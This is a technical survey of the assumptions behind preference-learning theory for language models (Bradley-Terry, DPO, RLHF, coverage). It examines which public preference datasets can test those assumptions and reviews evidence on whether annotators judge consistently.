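# Distributional assumptions in preference-learning theory, compared with real preference data

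## What do theories of preference learning assume about their data?

Preference learning uses machine learning to estimate what people want from the choices they make. For large language models, a human annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset. Sometimes a language model, called an LLM judge, chooses instead, and the data is then evidence about that judge and only indirectly about people. Developers use the dataset to make a model's responses more like the ones annotators chose.

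Theorems about preference learning concern how many comparisons are enough, whether the fitted scores approach the right ones, and whether a model trained on those scores improves. All of them depend on assumptions about how the choices were made.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Most training methods represent this comparison as a triple: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The triple doesn't include how much better the preferred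 response was, or why.

Developers use such triples to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score $r(x,y)$ that a computer can optimise. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that outputs one number. That component takes as input the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and response. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. In the simplest theory, the score is a weighted sum of these entries.

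Fitting the scores takes a rule that connects them to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any score difference into a probability. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. For a single comparison, this loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response scores one unit higher, and 1.31 when it scores one unit lower. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors.

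The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a further stage, in which the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model from which training starts. The objective is

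$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. The objective has an exact solution:

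$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A response's probability therefore depends exponentially on its score. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the trained model favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta=0.1$. Computing the solution directly would require a sum over all possible responses, so developers approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

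Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the score, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and no separate scores:

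$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of $y$'s probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. The $\sigma$ in this loss is still the Bradley-Terry curve, so DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

### Where the formula comes from

The logistic curve follows from a small story about choice. Response A has a fixed score $r_A$ and response B a fixed score $r_B$. At the moment of comparison each score picks up a random disturbance, $\varepsilon_A$ or $\varepsilon_B$, and the annotator chooses whichever total is larger. Suppose the disturbances are independent and both follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. Let $d=r_A-r_B$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens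 to equal $t$, then A wins whenever $\varepsilon_B$ is below $t+d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})\big)\,dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where the middle step substitutes $u=e^{-t}$. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Louis Thurstone had proposed the same kind of model in 1927, but with normal disturbances. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so if each disturbance has variance ½, their difference has variance 1. A then wins with probability $\Phi(r_A-r_B)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The function that converts a score difference into a choice probability is called the link function, and it is logistic for Bradley-Terry and cumulative normal for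 Thurstone.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for when to expect each noise distribution, assuming that an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it is approximately normal, and Thurstone's model follows. If it is their maximum, it follows an extreme-value distribution, typically the Gumbel, and Bradley-Terry follows. The argument concerns sensations, though, and may not apply to comparing two long answers about tax law. Hamilton and colleagues also note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

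A single example shows how much the formula commits its user to. Suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats C 73.1% of the time. The odds of A over B are 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. So A scores one unit above B, and B one unit above C. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add, which puts A two units above C, with odds of 7.39 to 1 and a win rate of 88.1%. Nobody has yet compared A with C; the other two pairs have already fixed the answer. Weaker assumptions leave more room:

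| Assumption | Implied rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 73.1% |
| Thurstone model | 89.1% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.1% |

Weak stochastic transitivity says that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong version says that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. A true rate of 75% for A over C would satisfy both versions but contradict both formulas. Telling the two formulas apart is much harder, because separating their predictions of 88.1% and 89.1% would take roughly four thousand independent judgments of the same pair. This is one reason formal tests of fit need unusual data.

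### The assumptions that theorems stack

A typical theorem rests on assumptions about people, how the dataset was collected, and the network that supplies the features. For example, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that choices follow Bradley-Terry, that one true reward exists, that it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that neither the features nor the weights exceed a fixed size. Under these assumptions, the error in the weights estimated from $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, measured only along directions in which the compared responses differ.

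The most basic assumption is that each annotator has a stable score for each response, which exists before the comparison and does not depend on it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates the claim that the person holds a preference from the claim that the annotation task captures it. Both are matters of degree, ranging from firm preferences to answers with no preference behind them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual abstraction as a fixed probability that one response beats another, with disagreement as noise around it. Consistency theorems state that estimates approach the true reward as data accumulate, which presupposes that a true reward exists and does not change.

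Papers often assume two kinds of independent noise. Within a comparison, the noise on one response must be unrelated to the noise on the other, or the Gumbel derivation above fails. Across comparisons, the outcome of one must carry no information about the noise in the next. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) states the sampling scheme as a numbered assumption, with two responses drawn independently from the reference model and a Bradley-Terry choice between them. Theorems about how fast error shrinks rely on this assumption. If each annotator supplies 100 comparisons, and that annotator's habits give any two of them a correlation of 0.05, then by the usual formula for clustered samples, 10,000 comparisons estimate an average about as precisely as 1,700 independent ones would. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang,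 Han and colleagues, 2026) notes a further condition, that the choice of which items to compare must not depend on their scores.

Annotator homogeneity is the assumption that everyone chooses according to the same scores, so disagreement is only noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a version in which each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias for or against each response. The randomness comes from which annotator is picked. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses has a logistic distribution, independently for every pair. Annotators may therefore differ, but not systematically, so one who always favours the shorter answer violates the assumption. Results that treat the fitted reward as the preference of the whole population rely on homogeneity.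 Without it, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win rate against the alternatives, as restated in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

Transitivity is a claim about probabilities rather than single votes. In the example above, with independent noise and one vote per pair, the three votes would form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time, even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a population's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, which is a violation of transitivity among majority choices. This condition ensures that a reward model can reproduce the order of the responses, but matching the exact win rates can require far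 more free parameters. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ win rates among $n$ responses, which could in principle take any values, while Bradley-Terry has $n-1$ free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 win rates and 9 parameters.

Assuming a logistic link is more restrictive still, since a population's preferences can be transitive but follow some other curve. Results that recover the size of score differences, not just their order, need the right link. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the standard result that, if choices follow Bradley-Terry, the scoring function that minimises the logistic loss is the true reward up to an additive constant. The DPO derivation uses the link in the same way.

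Assumptions about features matter more than their technical appearance suggests because comparisons are so sparse. On a public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe, annotators made 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a reward-modelling dataset, a given response usually appears in only one comparison, so its score has to be estimated from other responses with similar features. Theorems therefore require that features stay within a fixed range, or at least have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Error bounds for reward estimation use this condition partly because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Misjudging a win rate by half a percentage point changes the estimated score difference by 0.02 near an even split, but by more than 0.5 near 99.3%. Many proofs also hold the features fixed,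 although Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real training keeps adjusting them. Whether the features of actual language models have such distributions is a separate empirical question.

Finally, coverage requires the compared pairs in the dataset to include responses like those the trained model will produce. Guarantees about the trained model, as opposed to the reward model, rely on this condition. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines a global and a local version for data that come from the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\le C$ for every possible model $\pi$ and every response. Local coverage requires this only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best model, while local coverage is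 enough for RLHF, which samples new responses during training and can limit the KL divergence directly.

### False assumptions and changed conclusions

Several of these assumptions are surely false if taken literally. For example, no population's choices follow a logistic curve exactly. Whether a conclusion still holds when an assumption is false depends on the conclusion.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows in a simulation that a wrong assumption about noise can bias some of a model's estimates but not others. Each item's strength combines an individual score with an effect of measured characteristics, and the true values are known. When the simulated noise did not follow the standard logistic distribution that Bradley-Terry assumes, the usual Bradley-Terry estimate of one item's score was off by more than 0.16, but the same fitted model's estimates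 of the characteristics' effects stayed unbiased.

For reward models too, what the scores must get right depends on how they are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. That is enough if a system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Under a KL constraint, however, the trained model also depends on the spacing between scores, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that the wrong link can bias the rewards and misalign the trained model. For example, if the reference model gives three responses equally often, their true scores are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$, the optimal model gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, which have the same order, the figures become 2%, 5%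 and 94%.

Changing the spacing between scores does harm when it stretches some gaps more than others. Kallus shows that the optimal model stays the same if all scores for a prompt shift together, or if all scores everywhere stretch by one common factor, provided that the permitted divergence is fixed in advance. In experiments on control tasks with a known true reward, *Sign-SZPO* (2025) found that a mismatched link made both an online form of DPO and the combination of a reward model with PPO train worse. These experiments demonstrate the mechanism, but they do not show how far human choices depart from the logistic curve or whether the departure is large enough to matter.

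An assumption can also be true but lead to a guarantee that is almost useless. Global coverage ranges over every possible model, including one that always returns the same response, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response. A language model gives nearly every sequence of words some probability above zero, so the condition technically holds. But a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability below $10^{-30}$. $C$ then exceeds $10^{30}$, and an error bound that grows with $C$ is too large to be useful. Song and colleagues make the same point about the local constant, which is always finite but can be exponentially large.

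A good reward estimate also does not guarantee a good model, even when the assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which every condition of their theorem is true and the estimated weights converge, but a model that always picks the highest-scoring response gets an average reward at least 0.1 units below the best model's, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because responses that are rare in the data can score too high by chance. A cautious version that lowers the scores of such responses approaches the best model at the expected rate under the same coverage condition.

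## Which of these assumptions can existing preference datasets test?

A dataset can test an assumption only if it was possible for the collected data to contradict it. A preference cycle, for example, can appear only when people compare at least three responses to the same prompt, two at a time. Developers collected most preference data to train reward models, which doesn't require such comparisons, so many of the assumptions are hard to test on the data the theorems are about.

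### One pair per prompt

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers produced the data by chatting with language models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. Workers chose the better response on the helpfulness task and the more harmful one on the harmlessness task, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

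A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, each with a different prompt. This is because the prompt a reward model receives is the whole conversation so far, which grows after every choice. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, accordingly describes each sample as one prompt and one pair of responses.

Data with only two responses per prompt can't reveal a cycle or contradict the Bradley-Terry formula. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, a score difference of 1.39 gives that rate under the logistic link, and a difference of 0.84 gives it under Thurstone's normal link. Both links can match any rate strictly between 0 and 1, and no other comparison involves A or B. With $K$ responses to a prompt, there are $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ more win rates than free parameters, and only these extra win rates can contradict the formula. Two responses give no extra win rates, three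 give one and four give three.

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its predictions can be wrong. Bai and colleagues compared their models' predicted win rates with workers' choices on pairs held out of training. This test checks the formula, the features and the training together, and a flexible network can partly compensate for a wrong link function by stretching its scores.

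The published choices also leave out close calls. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Win rates in the published data are therefore probably further from 50% than in the full data.

### Many pairs from one ordering

More responses per prompt help reveal preference cycles only if people judge the pairs separately. Several datasets instead derive all their pairs from one ranking or one set of scores, which can never produce a cycle.

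The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments, from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. Nobody compared the comments directly. Stanford's documentation explains the inference: if comment A appeared after comment B and still has a higher score, readers presumably preferred A. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. Timing matters because early comments collect votes simply by being visible for longer. (One of the listed selection rules gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)

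SHP would contain no cycles even if every Reddit user had cyclic preferences, because its preference labels come from comparing comment scores. A post can contribute up to 50 comments, and so in principle 1,225 pairs, but all of these pairs depend on the same 50 scores. A cycle would require A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible.

The votes are not independent either, because voters can see the current score and a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford warns that independent voting might produce different preferences. The scores also don't give a win rate, since a reader can upvote one comment without having read the other.

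OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. A ranking can't contain a cycle, but a set of independent Bradley-Terry choices often would. If nine responses were equally good and each of the 36 choices were a separate coin flip, the choices would form a consistent ranking about once in 190,000 attempts.

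The InstructGPT data could test the assumption that comparisons are independent, and the assumption failed for pairs from the same ranking. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They attributed this to strong correlation between comparisons from the same task, and solved it by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

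Ratings, like rankings, can't reveal cyclic preferences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 participants to write their own prompts and rate responses from up to four models. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. Four of these ratings give up to six pairs, which can't form a cycle because they all come from a single numerical scale. Ratings do preserve how much better one response was than another, which a list of pairs loses, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise and makes participants harder to compare.

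UltraFeedback also consists of ratings, but they come from an LLM judge. *VPO* (2024), a paper on using vote counts in training, lists the two-response version of UltraFeedback among "human preference datasets" but notes that GPT-4 assigned the scores, from 1 to 10. *VPO* exponentiated these scores to turn them into target probabilities. If each response's probability is its share of the exponentiated total, scores of 8 and 7 give the higher-rated response a probability of $e^8/(e^8+e^7)$, or 73%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with GPT-4's scores as rewards. Probabilities calculated this way fit the formula automatically, so they are not evidence for it.

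### Noise and disagreement

A single vote for A could come from a population that unanimously prefers A or from one that is evenly split. A second annotator helps to distinguish these cases, because over many pairs, two annotators will always agree if the population is unanimous on each pair and will agree half the time if it is evenly split.

Even with votes from several annotators per pair, researchers can't separate noise from disagreement. Suppose 70% of votes on a pair go to A. Every annotator might be unsure and choose A with probability 70%, or 70% of annotators might always choose A and the rest always choose B. In both cases, two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). But if the same annotator judges the pair twice, the two answers match 58% of the time in the first case, assuming they are independent, and always match in the second. If a dataset has no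 repeats but identifies its annotators, researchers can track them across many pairs and check, for example, whether the same people keep choosing the shorter answer.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs. They could declare a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses in a pair serves as a preference. Both datasets included only combined labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ones. The original HelpSteer2 release also excluded pairs with high disagreement, which are the best evidence against annotator homogeneity.

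Community Alignment also lets researchers follow a person from one prompt to the next. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. HH-RLHF, by contrast, doesn't link choices to annotators. When Bai and colleagues first vetted their workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, but users of the public dataset can't check how much those people's habits influenced the data.

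Annotators for Community Alignment chose the best of four responses, which leaves the order of the other three unknown. These choices also can't contradict the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, in which the probability of choosing a response with score $r$ is proportional to $e^r$. If ten people choose A four times, B three times, C twice and D once, scores of $\ln 4$, $\ln 3$, $\ln 2$ and 0 reproduce those shares exactly. To test the formula, researchers would need to offer some of the same responses in a different set.

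Full rankings from many people would reveal more. OpenAI collected input from over 1,000 people on how its models should behave and published the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria behind people's preferences. In one published record, 14 people ranked the same four answers to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. Seven ranked answer A above B, six ranked B above A, and one ranked them equally. Although each person's ranking is transitive, the majority preferences of such a group could form a cycle.

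Even many labels per pair can't reveal a disagreement if the responses are too similar. For example, people who would disagree about a religious answer may appear to agree if every answer they see is secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models, drawing each response independently, as is usual. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together, with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. GPT-4o classified the responses, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on labelled examples.

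### Comparisons between models

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that one public release has 33,000 conversations. Because visitors write their own prompts, each pair of responses usually gets one vote. But visitors can compare the same two models thousands of times, so researchers can estimate the models' win rate precisely and check whether win rates across models are transitive or follow Bradley-Terry.

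Those win rates are averages over prompts, and averages can form a cycle even when no single prompt does. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and voters rank three models A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. Averaging can also hide cycles. If half of all prompts produce one cycle and the other half produce its reverse, every win rate averages 50%.

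The Bradley-Terry formula has the same problem, because it can hold exactly on every prompt and still fit the overall win rates between models poorly. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good on half the prompts, and on the other half A scores 4 units above B and B scores 4 units above C. Overall, A beats B and B beats C 74% of the time each. From those two rates, the formula predicts that A beats C 89% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because A still beats C only half the time on the prompts where the models are equally good.

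### What each design can test

In the table, "pair repeated" refers to whether anyone judges the same two responses again.

| Dataset | Who judged | Responses compared per prompt | Labels per pair | Pair repeated? | Annotators identifiable? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 2 | 1 | No | No | Only the predictions of a fitted reward model |
| SHP | Reddit voters | Up to 50 | 1, inferred from votes | No | No | No assumption about individual choices |
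| InstructGPT rankings | About 40 contractors | 4 to 9 | Mostly 1 | Rarely | Data not public | Independence of pairs from one ranking |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 4, or 2 in the binarised version | 1, from scores | No | Not applicable | Nothing about people |
| HelpSteer2 | Human annotators | 2 | 3 to 5, from scores | By other people | Individual labels available | Whether people agree on a pair |
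| MultiPref | Human annotators | 2 | 4 | By other people | Individual labels available | Whether people agree on a pair |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 2 | 1 | Rarely | In some releases | Transitivity and Bradley-Terry between models |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Up to 4, then 2 | 1, from ratings | No | Yes, by pseudonym | Whether tastes differ between people, across prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators | 4, with one chosen | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | By other people | Yes | Annotator homogeneity |
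| OpenAI public input | Over 1,000 people | 4, ranked | Several | By other people | Yes, by pseudonym | Annotator homogeneity, cycles in majority preferences |

None of these designs is built around showing the same pair to the same person twice, so none measures an individual annotator's noise directly.

The documentation alone is enough to check some assumptions about sampling, such as the assumption that both responses are independent draws from the reference model. In HH-RLHF, the two responses could come from different models, and for about 54,000 of the comparisons, the researchers also used a preference model to select responses from a larger number of samples, usually 16. Community Alignment deliberately departs from independence, since one model writes three of the four opening responses together so that they will differ. Fang and colleagues require that the choice of which items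 to compare not depend on their scores, but from the second turn of a PRISM conversation, both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest in the first.

### What 1.3 million comparisons leave untested

LFQA-HP-1M is a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Jahan and colleagues assembled it from SHP-2 (an expanded SHP that also covers Stack Exchange), the Chatbot Arena conversations, and LFQA-Eval (about 17,000 long-form questions). To select only questions that need a detailed explanation, they used the language model Llama-4 to classify about 900,000 prompts and kept the classifications in which it was most confident. They had earlier tested the classification instructions on 100 prompts by comparing Llama-4's labels with those of human annotators. Of the prompts Llama-4 accepted, 92% were long-form questions, but it missed 41% of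 such questions.

The final LFQA-HP-1M dataset covers 300,000 questions, with an average of more than four comparisons each, but it is probably a poor test for cycles in human preferences. If each Arena conversation and each LFQA-Eval question supplies one comparison, those two sources contribute at most about 53,000 comparisons, and roughly 96% of the dataset must come from SHP-2. SHP-2 derives its preferences from forum scores, so they cannot form cycles. A search for cycles in LFQA-HP-1M would therefore find few or none, mostly because of how Stanford built SHP-2.

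Jahan and colleagues checked transitivity only for LLM judges, and found violation rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three models. A near-zero rate in the human data would not show that people are more consistent, because that data comes from forum scores, which rule out cycles. The LLM judges compared answers in separate pairs, so cycles were possible.

Larger collections can also make it unclear who made a choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, human annotators checked some of the pairs. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The much larger second stage used only language models and reward models to label and filter pairs. To test an assumption about human choice on such a collection, a researcher would first have to find out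 where each label came from.

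## Does the same annotator give the same answer twice?

The Bradley-Terry model allows an annotator to give different answers to the same comparison. If an annotator prefers A to B with probability 80%, they should pick B one time in five, because the model assumes that each comparison adds new noise to two fixed scores. Testing this requires a separate experiment, because standard datasets rarely repeat a pair.

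A single agreement rate can't refute the model, since any rate from 50% to 100% fits some set of score differences. The model's stronger prediction is that, if scores are stable and noise is independent, an annotator's chance of choosing A should be the same next week, with the order of the two responses swapped, or after a different task.

### Seventy-five repeated choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts, and the next subsection explains the final column.

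| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval | Implied choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% | 0.85 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% | 0.71 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% | 0.80 |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the repeats as independent, when only ten people supplied them. If some people are more consistent than others, so that results from the same person correlate at 0.1, the 75 repeats carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to between 54% and 80%. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could also be due to chance. If both kinds of answer were equally repeatable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. Reliably detecting a true 15-point gap would take about 150 repeats of each kind.

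The 68% figure may also understate how consistent people are. Participants could answer "about the same", and a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a mismatch. If ten of the 24 mismatches were of this kind, people would have picked the same side in 51 of the other 65 cases, or 78%.

### From agreement to choice probabilities

Suppose an annotator chooses A with probability $p$ each time, independently. Both answers are A with probability $p^2$ and both are B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the rate of self-agreement is

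$$a = p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

for the more likely choice. An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies that $p$ is 0.8, but only if every pair is equally hard. A mix of easy and hard pairs can give the same rate. If people never wavered on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. On average, they would then make the more likely choice 68% of the time instead of 80%.

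This inconsistency limits how accurate a reward model can be. Even a model with exactly the right probability for every choice would predict a person's next choice only 68% to 80% of the time, depending on the mix. For the "much better" pairs, the limit is between 74% and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on such pairs, and the model was right 72.8% of the time, which may be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the limit.

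A third judgment of each pair wouldn't distinguish a constant $p$ of 0.8 from the mix of certainties and coin flips. The chance that two answers match is $1-2p(1-p)$, and the chance that three match is $1-3p(1-p)$, so both match rates depend only on the average of $p(1-p)$. Four judgments would help, because they would split two against two on 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

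### More people, looser repeats

Studies with more participants repeat a similar question rather than the same choice between the same two responses. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years. In each of four trials, they talked to four models, then ranked the models and separately rated each one from 0 to 100. The top-ranked model also had the top rating in 68.8% of trials, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance. The rankings and ratings put about 78% of model pairs in the same order. People gave both answers within minutes of each other, so much of the inconsistency came from asking the question in two ways.

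Participants' general views seemed steadier over the two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited it when given the chance. This is an easier test because people read their old answer before giving the new one.

More definite questions may produce more repeatable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were in meaning on a five-point scale. Of 24 ratings repeated with the responses in reverse order, 19 were identical and none changed by more than one point. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters who followed written rules for choosing the better of two text annotations agreed with themselves 90.5% of the time, which implies a $p$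 of 0.95 if all pairs were equally hard. Answers to a looser question were less consistent in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), where one annotator rated the same images six months apart with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). These tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the question, and none concerns preferences between language model responses.

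### Answers with no preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some inconsistent answers aren't noisy readings of a preference. It draws on two older findings. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were only being cooperative. Paul Slovic and others later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

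Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can use. But they object that a noise model can't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answer depends on wording or order.

Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence includes 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that annotators expressed no preference in 25 of the 44 cases. They classed the preferences in another 14 as constructed on the spot, including one case where a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54.

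These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only inconsistent pairs, as they acknowledge. Their classification is also partly circular, because they inferred that a person had no preference from their own view that the content gave no basis for one.

A more serious problem is that their estimate of prevalence includes pairs with different responses, which annotators are supposed to score differently. They report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In a robustness check on a much larger pool, about 54% to 55% of pairs were inconsistent, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If the rate measured instability, it should fall as the prompts become more alike. The flat rate suggests that most of these pairs contained different responses.

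Kirk and colleagues, who built the original PRISM dataset, examined a different set of 44 cases in which one participant scored identical responses, without selecting for disagreement. The median gap between scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with 35.4 when different people scored the same response. Participants usually saw the identical responses together, so this measures how consistently people use the slider and provides little evidence about whether their preferences last.

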